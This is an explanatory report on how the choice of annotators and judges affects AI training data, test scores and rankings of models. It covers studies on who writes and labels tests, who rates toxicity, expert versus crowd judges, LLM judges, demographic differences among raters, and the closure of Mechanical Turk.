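Labellers who follow the client's view help a developer apply a policy consistently, but the results are misleading if the developer presents them as what people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one approach in which labellers extend the designers' own judgement, as at OpenAI, which screened InstructGPT's labellers partly for agreement with its researchers.

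Stress could cause a shared bias too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer different answers than they otherwise would, and that the bias would not average out if many raters worked in the same conditions. They propose ways to test the idea but have no results yet.

Unreliable raters can change the data, whatever makes them unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers think people often answer without a settled opinion. Haste could also make answers inconsistent, but their result does not show that it did.

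### How large the effects are

The table shows the main results as the percentage of items that people got right. In the proofreading experiments, one spelling mistake out of 20 counts as 5 percentage points.

| Change | Effect in percentage points | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| An extra dollar for finding spelling mistakes | +6 to +6.5 | Moderate; similar results in two experiments |
| A one-dollar quality bonus for transcription | No clear effect | Moderate; two tasks |
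| Guaranteed base payment, with no quality bonus | −6.5 to −7.5 | Moderate; one experiment |
| Seeing a photograph for 1 second instead of 0.1 | +9.5 | High for the direction, low for the exact size |
| Judging a model after training on human feedback | −7.4 to −15.6 | High for these models; the time limit's share is unknown |

The effects of pay and realistic time limits on preference comparisons matter most for today's chatbots, but nobody seems to have measured them. I expect more time and better instructions to help more than a higher piece rate, at least where raters need to check facts.

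The case for fair pay does not depend on these numbers. Someone who spends an hour finding spelling mistakes has worked for an hour, whether or not a higher wage would have helped her find one more. If better data were the only reason to pay fairly, a requester could justify low wages by citing the finding that people did good work for very low pay. *Pay for performance* reports that finding and still calls low pay unethical. Huang, Fleisig and Klein recommend paying about $15 an hour but not much more, because they think very high pay attracts careless work. That may be sensible advice about data quality, but it is no reason to think workers deserve at most $15.

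## When different people write or label the test

Changing who writes or labels a test can change the test, even if the pay, time limit and instructions stay the same. Question writers have their own habits of wording, and labellers differ in what they know and what they find offensive. The same model's measured accuracy can therefore vary with who wrote or labelled the test.

### Models that learn the writer

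Many language tests come with training questions written by the same workers who wrote the test. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three such datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* In each, a few people wrote a large share of the examples.

| Dataset | What workers wrote | Examples | Writers | Share from the five most prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Sentences that follow from a given sentence, contradict it or do neither | 402,517 | 380 | 22% |
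| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice questions based on a science fact | 5,457 | 84 | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge | 11,096 | 132 | 70% |

Suppose a worker writes questions with four options and makes the right answer the longest one 70% of the time. A model can score 70% on her questions by always picking the longest option, without knowing anything about the subject. It would score 25% by doing the same on questions from someone without this habit.

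Geva and colleagues tested for such effects by taking BERT, a language model from 2018, and training it further on each dataset's questions. BERT is tiny by current standards but was close to the best on all three datasets at the time.

In their first experiment, they added a code to every question to identify its writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain may be due to chance (p = 0.12). The code contains no information about science or common sense, so it can help only if knowing the writer makes the right answer easier to guess.

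They then removed the code and trained BERT to name the writer from the text alone. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer (1 is perfect). BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for the MNLI writers. So on the two smaller datasets, a model could pick up on a prolific writer's habits without the code.

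For the third experiment, Geva and colleagues left some writers out of the training data and tested BERT on their questions. They compared the result with a random split of the same size, in which the same people could write both training and test questions. For groups of five people who had each written little, the change in accuracy was:

| Dataset | Change across five groups of unseen writers (percentage points) |
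|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The 23-point drop comes from a group that wrote only about 44 questions, so it amounts to about ten more wrong answers, and its exact size means little. But accuracy fell by at least 12 points in all five OpenBookQA groups, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The new writers might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out all the questions by one prolific writer, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training data, removing other questions to keep its size constant. A few examples should raise accuracy sharply if the writer's questions were only unfamiliar, but make little difference if they were hard. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the top writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed in MNLI.

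This is good evidence that unfamiliarity matters, but Geva and colleagues ran the check only on prolific writers, while the 23-point drop involved people who wrote little. BERT could also have learned a writer's favourite topics from the moved questions, not just her phrasing.

MNLI probably showed little effect because it has 400,000 examples and its writers contributed more evenly, so any one person's habits affect only a small part of the dataset.

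Today's chatbots usually take a test without first training on its questions, so they have less opportunity to learn its writers' habits. They could still learn them if the questions leak into their training data, or if the same contractors write both training and test material. BERT's results show how learning these habits can inflate a score, but are a poor guide to how much it inflates scores now. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people to write the training and test questions, which still seems sensible.

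### ImageNet, rebuilt with new answers

People who label a test can also decide which items get into it. To build ImageNet, one of the photograph tests in the 2021 audit of label errors, researchers collected candidate pictures for each category and had Mechanical Turk workers select the ones that showed it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the process with new photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. At least ten workers judged each photograph. Recht and colleagues then chose 10,000 that workers had accepted about as often as the originals.

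Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, far more than the margin of error, which is about one point with 10,000 photographs. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models barely changed. The newest models lost slightly less than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had tuned them too closely to the old test.

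Recht and colleagues also built two other test sets from the same pool of candidates, and found that accuracy depended heavily on how readily workers had accepted the photographs:

| How the photographs were chosen | Average share of workers who accepted them | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the originals | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers accepted them | 85% | −3.2 |
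| The most widely accepted in each category | 93% | +2.1 |

The researchers had removed wrong labels by hand, so this 14-point range comes mainly from which correctly labelled photographs were included. But workers had accepted the original photographs only 71% of the time, so the matched set should not have been harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the puzzle to the small number of answers per photograph. Suppose every photograph in an old test is so clear that all workers accept it. A researcher has 500 equally clear new photographs and 500 doubtful ones that 80% of workers would accept. To match the old test, she keeps only photographs that everyone she asks accepts. With five workers, a doubtful photograph has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of getting in. If a model is right on 90% of clear photographs and 50% of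 doubtful ones, its accuracy depends on how many workers she asks:

| Workers per photograph | Clear photographs kept | Doubtful photographs kept | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 164 | 80% |
| 10 | 500 | 54 | 86% |
| 40 | 500 | 0 | 90% |

The workers are equally good in all three rows, and only the number of answers differs. The researcher chose the photographs because their existing answers were perfect, so she can find the problem only by asking new people.

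Engstrom and colleagues did this with 40 workers per photograph. The new workers accepted the originals 85.2% of the time and the replacements 80.7%. Adjusting for these rates reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 answers give an imperfect estimate, and correcting for that reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The selection effect therefore accounts for about 8 of the original 11.7 points.

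Engstrom and colleagues paid their workers about twice as much per batch as Recht's and required a 95% approval record, which may be why both acceptance rates were higher than before. These changes probably don't explain the difference between the two sets, since workers saw old and new photographs mixed together. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with Recht's original answers, but used five per photograph instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 points to 14. I find this the most convincing evidence, because neither the pay nor the screening had changed.

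Some of the remaining gap could come from a change in workers' standards over the years. The original photographs had satisfied workers twice, years apart, while the replacements had to satisfy only the later group.

### Who finds a post toxic

Researchers can find out how often workers accept a photograph by collecting more answers, but they still have to decide whose opinion should count. That decision matters most for labels of toxicity and safety.

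Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate the offensiveness of 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. For the posts that were prejudiced against Black people, the main differences were:

| Characteristic of the rater | Association with rating the posts as offensive |
|---|---|
| Higher score on a scale of racist beliefs | r = −0.51 |
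| Conservative, compared with liberal | r = −0.37 |
| Woman, compared with man | d = 0.32 |
| Black, compared with White | d = 0.30 |

Here *r* is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and *d* is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.30 is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, it means a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen White rater about 58% of the time. Raters' beliefs were much more strongly associated with their ratings than their race was.

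Differences between raters also depended on the content of the posts. Black and White raters did not differ significantly in their ratings of harmless posts in African American English. In a second study, with 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in this dialect somewhat more offensive than liberal raters did, the reverse of the pattern for anti-Black posts.

Groups of raters can differ little on average but much more on individual items. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared US raters from an African American pool, an LGBTQ pool, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated the toxicity of each of 25,500 news comments. The control pool's odds of choosing a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. Yet on about 12% of comments,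 the control pool's average differed from each of the other pools' by at least a point on a four-point scale.

These disagreements went in both directions. All five control raters, but none of the African American raters, labelled as toxic a sarcastic remark that a man was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. The two groups gave the opposite verdicts on a comment pointedly noting that a killer was black and the victims were white.

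Some of the 12% must be due to chance, since two groups of five people from the same pool would also sometimes differ. Goyal and colleagues note that 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no disagreement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected two thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two identity groups.

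They also trained a model on each pool's labels and tested the three models on existing datasets. On HateCheck, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best and the one trained on African American raters' labels did worst. On a set of news comments, the order was reversed. Neither result shows whose labels are better, because the answer keys came from other people with views of their own.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found more disagreement in *ModelCitizens*. Members and non-members of eight groups rated machine-written posts about those groups, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Non-members called posts toxic more often overall, but in posts about Asians they more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. Existing toxicity detectors averaged 63.6% accuracy when judged against members' ratings. Because each side had only three raters, the 27.5% again includes some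 ordinary disagreement between individuals.

### A hundred raters per conversation

Large groups of raters reduce that problem. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

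The crowd's majority label differed from an in-house safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. A model that always matched the experts would therefore score 66% against the crowd. In most of the disagreements, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the crowd had called it safe.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same data. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when they returned. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. If a developer used the majority vote of three raters, the chance of an "unsafe" label would be about 30% with raters like the White group and 78% with raters like the Black group.

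Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap may be much smaller. Across the dataset, they found that effects often depended on combinations of factors, such as ethnicity and gender, or ethnicity and how harmful the conversation was.

### Studies that find little effect

A few unusual individuals may account for part of an apparent difference between groups. If one of five older raters in a study is very strict and rates hundreds of posts, older people may look strict in general. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) tried to avoid this in *Who and What?*, a reanalysis of four datasets of harmful language. Their statistical model allowed for how strict each rater was in general and how offensive each post was in general.

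In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic then had a clear effect by itself, even though one dataset's creators had reported such effects. Some combinations of rater and post characteristics still mattered. For example, older raters responded more strongly than younger ones to the number of hateful words in a post.

Maurer and colleagues also randomly split the raters of a third dataset into two similar halves. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. A developer who finds that raters from one country are stricter about certain posts should therefore check the result with new raters from that country before relying on it. The researchers chose a method that gives less weight to small and uncertain effects, so they may have missed some real ones.

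Demographics may add little once a developer knows what raters think. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, used individuals' survey answers and demographics, among other inputs, to predict their toxicity ratings. Demographics guessed from the survey answers improved predictions about as much as the real ones.

These results are compatible with the large gaps on particular items, because a group's strictness about one kind of post can cancel out its leniency about another in the group's average. Sap and colleagues also found that beliefs mattered more than race, so a requester who balances a worker pool by age, gender and race may still get a narrow range of opinions. It seems more useful to ask workers about relevant attitudes and to collect extra answers from the people a post targets.

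### Telling the causes apart

When a new group of people produces a different score, the developer needs to know why, because the remedies differ:

| Cause | How to check for it | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Different skill | Compare the groups on items with independently confirmed answers | Train workers or recruit people with the relevant knowledge |
| Different views | Collect many answers per group and see whether the gap persists with new members | State whose view the label represents, or report a score for each group |
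| Different habits | Add a few of the new writers' questions to the training data and see whether accuracy jumps | Use different writers for training and testing |
| Different numbers of answers | Ask new people about the items already chosen | Collect more answers, and check the selection with answers that played no part in it |

Skill and views are the hardest to separate. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of tweeted images from young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Local people with community ties labelled the images very differently from graduate students whom the researchers had trained. The local people probably know better what a local phrase means, but both groups could understand a picture perfectly and still disagree about whether it is worrying enough to act on.

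The same doubt applies to the conversations that experts called unsafe and the crowd called safe. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard, since they write the company's guidelines. A developer could check which by showing the crowd the reasons the experts recorded for their labels. Raters who had missed a danger would probably change their answers, while those who had understood it and thought it acceptable would have less reason to.

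## When different people judge the outputs

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so comparisons of chatbots' answers depend on the judges' opinions. Replacing the judges can change which of two answers wins, how high a model scores, or how the models rank. Verdicts on single pairs of answers change often. Rankings change less often, mainly when models have similar scores or the new judges value something different.

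### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha measured the effect on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the dataset had 227 annotators in all, and the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field.

Each group had only two judges, so it often had no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one group chose a winner while the other called a tie. The six models still ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used.

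The same thing happened with MT-bench, a smaller set of chatbot comparisons. Its creators and a group of recruited experts labelled 30.5% of 246 comparisons differently and named opposite winners on 8.5%, but both groups' labels put six models in the same order.

The groups disagreed about as often when the two models were further apart in quality as when they were similar and the choice might hardly matter. Jha divided all the MultiPref comparisons into thirds by the gap in quality between the two models, and the groups' labels differed on 48% to 51% of the comparisons in each third.

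### Why the order held

A win rate is an average, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose experts and crowd workers both judge a model in 3,500 comparisons and pick opposite winners in 320 of them. If switching from experts to crowd workers turns 170 of the model's wins into losses and 150 of its losses into wins, its win rate falls by only 0.6 percentage points. If all 320 changes went against the model, its win rate would fall by 9.1 points.

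Most of the changes in MultiPref did cancel out. The switch from experts to crowd workers lowered one model's win rate by 2.1 points, raised another's by 2.8, and had effects between these on the other four. Two models swap places only if the lower one gains more from the switch, relative to the higher one, than the gap between them. Jha estimated that the switch changes the gap between two models with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If these changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, then

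chance of a swap = share of the curve more than (gap ÷ 2.6) standard deviations above the centre

For two models 0.8 points apart, 0.8 ÷ 2.6 is 0.31 standard deviations, and 38% of a bell curve lies above that point.

| Gap between two models (points) | Chance that they swap |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 11.1 | Almost none |

The closest pair in the MultiPref ranking was 0.8 points apart, so it could easily have swapped.

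A longer ranking has more neighbouring pairs, and the gaps between them are smaller if the models cover the same range of win rates. Ten models spread evenly over MultiPref's 20-point range would be 2.2 points apart. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap would be roughly 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. Jha's more exact figure is 86%, compared with 28% for six models and over 99.9% for twenty.

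The ten-model figure would be lower if the extra models were much better or worse than the original six, because the gaps would then shrink less. MT-bench may have kept its order because its leading models were well separated. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that changing the top model required removing 92 of MT-bench's 3,355 votes, but only two of Chatbot Arena's.

### How far to trust the estimates

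The estimated chance of 0.28 that at least one pair of the six models swaps places seems too low for this ranking. It assumes that the models are evenly spaced, four points apart, but the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With those gaps, the same method gives a chance of about 0.6. Jha also drew repeated random samples of the comparisons and found a different order for the two groups in 28% of them. Those samples reused the same people's judgements, so they show how much the result depends on which comparisons are in the dataset, but not what a new group of judges would do. The close match between this 28% and the estimate of 0.28 may be a coincidence.

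Six models are also too few to check whether the shifts follow a bell curve. The calculation treats each model's shift as unrelated to the others', but the shifts of two versions of the same chatbot are probably related. If crowd workers like the style that both versions share, both will gain from the switch, and they may be less likely to swap places.

The rule for settling split votes also mattered. Jha tried four rules on all 10,461 comparisons, and the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. Three of the rules, including the one Jha had used for the ranking, left the order unchanged, but the fourth moved four of the six models. Jha attributes this to a quirk of the dataset, in which judges favoured the second answer far more often than the first. Still, the ranking changed with an arbitrary choice about split votes, although it had not changed with the judges.

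### What chance alone would do

The two experts judging each comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a second pair of experts would also have given many labels that differed from the first pair's. Jha did not compare two samples from the same pool, which makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from expertise.

Looking only at comparisons on which each pair agreed does not solve this problem. Suppose experts and crowd workers have identical tastes, and in both groups 80% prefer one answer and 20% the other on every comparison. Two judges from the same group would both pick the popular answer 64% of the time and both pick the unpopular one 4% of the time. The expert pair and the crowd pair would therefore each agree but pick opposite winners in 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 = 5.1% of comparisons, and would agree on the same winner in 41.1%. So even with no difference between the groups,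 11% of the comparisons that pass Jha's filter would have opposite winners, more than the 9.2% in MultiPref.

The shifts in win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Each model took part in about 3,500 comparisons on average. Under Jha's tie rule, the two groups named opposite winners on 29.8% of all comparisons, and on another 15.1% only one group called a tie. If each disagreement were equally likely to help or hurt a model, its win rate would typically shift by about 1 point. The shifts Jha found had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the groups probably did favour somewhat different models.

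A second sample of judges from the same pool could still reorder models whose scores are very close. If each model's score typically shifted by 1 point, two models 0.8 points apart would swap places about 29% of the time, and two models 2 points apart would swap about 8% of the time.

### Translators and crowd workers

Researchers who evaluate machine translation had found larger effects several years earlier. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked crowd workers and professional translators to score translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The judges did not know which translations came from people. For Chinese to English, the order of the ten translations changed a great deal:

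| Translation | Rank by crowd workers | Rank by professionals |
|---|---|---|
| THUNLP (machine) | 1 | 7 |
| Human A | 2 | 1 |
| DeepMind (machine) | 3 | 8 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5 | 3 |
| Human B | 7 | 2 |
| WeChat AI (machine) | 8 | 4 |

The crowd workers rated a machine above both human translators, but their average scores ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, so small differences decided the order. The professionals' averages ranged from 3.89 to 4.34, and they rated both human translations well above the best machine's.

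The ranking changed much less for English to German. The main exception was a human translation that deliberately paraphrased the text. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, but crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Adding more crowd workers does not cancel out a preference like this, because it lowers the same kind of translation each time.

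The comparison is not perfectly even, since each passage had three ratings from professionals but only one from a crowd worker. Extra ratings alone can change the ranking. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a slightly different ranking when three annotators scored each passage instead of one. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals mark individual errors, and estimated that coming close to their full ranking would take 951 such ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

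### Teachers, workers and novelists

Stories are harder to judge than translations because there is no original to compare them with. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers rate 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model. Ratings ran from 1 to 5. These are the averages for how well the stories fitted their prompts:

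| Judges and method | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both stories side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The range in the top row comes from repeating the same task with new workers on three days. On two of the days the human stories averaged 3.71, and on the third only 3.46, almost the same as GPT-2's score. Two samples of workers from the same pool could therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-2 had caught up with human writers.

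Workers came much closer to the teachers when they saw a human story next to GPT-2's. The gap between their ratings of the two grew to 0.79 points, compared with the teachers' 1.28. So some of the original difference between workers and teachers came from workers having nothing to compare a story with, not from a lack of skill. The teachers had rated all 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's, while most workers rated only one or two stories. Haste probably contributed too. Karpinska and colleagues found that workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story supplied about 42% of the ratings.

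Newer models write far better than GPT-2, but whether readers prefer AI or human writing can still depend on their expertise. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by AI models with passages by trained writers, all imitating famous authors. The judges were 28 people from creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. When the models had only instructions and examples, the judges from writing programmes chose the AI passage for writing quality about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13), and the Prolific readers chose it about 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.82).

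Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained one model further on each author's complete works. After this training, both groups preferred the AI's writing, at 58% and 70%. The groups still differed by 12 points, but which group judged the writing no longer changed whether the human or the AI won.

### Which side LLM judges take

Developers often check an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person, by measuring how often it agrees with people. The result depends on who those people are. Jha tested three open-weight models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with crowd workers than with experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. Where the two groups' labels differed, the judge that most favoured the crowd workers agreed with them 46.3% of the time, with the experts 34.0% and with neither group 19.7%.

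Jha first suspected that noise in the labels had caused this lean. If so, the more consistent judges should have leaned more strongly, but the results showed the opposite, and Jha withdrew the explanation. Whether the models learned crowd workers' tastes in training remains untested.

How a developer prompts a judge can matter more than which people it is compared with. When Jha reversed the order of the two answers, the three judges changed 24% to 45% of their verdicts. When Jha changed the output format, one judge's verdicts matched its earlier ones only 47.2% of the time.

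*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) also found that an LLM judge agreed with ordinary users more often than with specialists on questions about diet and mental health. It agreed with ordinary users 80% of the time. When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert, it agreed with specialists more often, and its agreement with ordinary users fell to 76%.

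*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that an AI judge's agreement with human raters depended on who the raters were. The study used 1,600 summaries of news articles, which three experts and five crowd workers had rated. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers' (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). A judge with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest one agreed much better with the experts, but no better with the crowd workers.

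Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended on which article was being summarized, and hardly at all on which of the 16 systems had written the summary. The choice of system accounted for about 1% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. A ranking of the systems based on the crowd's ratings would therefore mean very little, even if the workers agreed closely.

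This may explain why the results conflict. If a crowd's ratings don't distinguish between systems, an LLM judge whose ratings do will show little agreement with the crowd. In MultiPref, people compared two answers directly, which makes differences easier to see. Narayanan also points out that the experts saw each other's first ratings before giving their final ones, while the crowd workers rated only once, so the gap between the two groups can't be attributed to expertise alone. Jha's finding covers only three LLM judges on one dataset.

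### Older and younger judges

Members of the public can also disagree in ways that affect a ranking of models. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. The project, HUMAINE, grouped people by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. Participants chose their own topics and talked to two models at once for at least three turns.

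Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best, and did better with older people than with younger people.

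Some of these shifts must be due to chance. Each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model, so a simple win rate has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues reduced this problem with a statistical model that combined data from all the groups. The groups were of similar size, so chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics. But many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a shift of one or two places among them means little.

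Judges also found some questions much harder to answer than others. They called a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked to pick an overall winner, but in 65% when asked to compare trust, ethics and safety. A conversation about a recipe may give people no reason to trust one model more than the other. Using conversations about riskier subjects might reduce the number of ties, but using a different group of judges wouldn't.

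### Judging styles

Prolific, whose staff ran HUMAINE, later played down the role of demographics. *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and data up to June 2026, groups judgements by how the judge's verdicts on separate qualities compare with their overall choice. In about 42% of cases, the judge preferred the chosen model on every quality, or on all but one, which was tied. In 41%, one or more qualities decided the choice and the others were tied. In 17%, the judge chose a model despite preferring its rival on at least one quality.

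People tended to repeat their style. Those who judged more than once were on average 2.7 times as likely to show the same detailed pattern again as chance would predict. Age, country, education and ethnicity had almost no connection with style, with a measured association of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prolific says that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but that figure seems to come from a result about how much people wrote in optional comments.

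Some of the repetition may come from how people fill in forms. Someone who clicks the same model for every question will show the same style each time, whether or not they considered each quality separately. Prolific has not yet asked people to judge the same comparisons twice, so it cannot tell how stable their actual preferences are.

The same analysis found clear differences between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's best model ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. These differences are compatible with the weak results for individuals. Suppose 52% of younger people prefer model A to model B, compared with 48% of older people. Guessing someone's vote from their age would be right only 52% of the time. But with 10,000 votes from each age group, A would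 clearly lead among the young and B among the old.

Prolific sells access to research participants, so it benefits if developers decide they need large, varied samples. The finding about demographics partly goes against that interest, since Prolific recruits people by demographic group. However, Prolific proposes learning more about participants' psychology and attitudes next, and that work would also need its participants. Prolific has published the data behind the original paper, so other researchers can check the results on age, but it does not release the later conversations.

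### Differences between countries

An older dataset allows comparisons beyond Britain and the United States. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 21 models, collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked with the models about topics of their choice. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States, Llama-7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B seven places higher in Africa.

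These shifts are larger than those in HUMAINE but less certain. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, almost any of the top ten models could come out ahead. At least 600 participants were in Britain or the United States, which leaves at most about 900 for the rest of the world. A shift of seven places in one region could depend a good deal on who happened to take part.

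The topic of conversation also affected how well models did. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. People in the United States asked about abortion more often than people in other regions. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation to reduce the effect of topic, but participants still wrote their own questions. Usually only one person rated each conversation, so the data cannot show whether people from two countries would judge the same answer differently.

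All the participants spoke English and came from Prolific, and *PLURAL* (2026) criticises the dataset for leaning heavily towards Western countries. The dataset may therefore miss differences among people who use chatbots in other languages.

Even with a perfectly representative sample, no model would have suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model was the favourite of at most 45% of the people who saw it alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for the whole country. When only men chose, people who were not men tended to end up with a model they liked less.

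### When a change of judges matters

When people disagree about a pair of answers, the verdict on that pair can depend on who judges it. This matters most to developers who use each label separately, for example to train a reward model. Jha expects reward models to be affected but tested only LLM judges.

Scores change when the new judges favour a particular kind of output, as the crowd workers favoured literal translations. If the shift is larger than the gap between two models, their ranking changes too. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, so a shift of a few points among its new labellers could not have changed which model won. The trained and general readers of AI prose differed by about 30 points, which was enough to change the winner.

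A developer can test for this by asking two samples from the usual pool and one sample from another pool to judge the same outputs. If the two samples from the usual pool differ from each other as much as they differ from the third, the developer needs more judgements before attributing the difference to who the judges are. A small trial will not be enough if the models are close. With 350 comparisons per model instead of MultiPref's 3,500, chance would typically move a win rate by about 3 points, which could easily hide a shift of the size Jha found.

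## When a platform closes or AI does the workers' tasks

A developer can compare an old pool of workers with a new one only while both are available. Amazon shut Amazon Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, so everyone who relied on it can no longer make that comparison.

### Five weeks' notice

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in two steps. On 30 July 2026, it stopped accepting new customers but said that existing users would "not be impacted". In *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, AWS also promised that existing customers could continue "as normal", though it planned no new features. On 25 August, Amazon announced in a banner that the site would close permanently on 30 September. Its only explanation was that it had decided this "following an assessment".

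Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that only a fraction of users saw the banner about the closure and that most workers she met learned of it from each other rather than from Amazon. Kauffman did the work full time after an illness and later organised with Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group. A bulk e-mail followed on 27 August, thanking workers and urging them to update their payment details. Mechanical Turk's users got about five weeks' notice. AWS typically gives 12 months' notice before ending a service, according to its *Services in Sunset*.

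Others have explained the closure more fully than Amazon has. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, told CNBC that Amazon had put less into the site while rivals grew, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points to AI systems taking over simple tasks. Amazon has confirmed neither explanation, though both may be right. The number of people who lost income is also unclear, because the usual figure of 500,000 workers comes from Amazon's old product pages.

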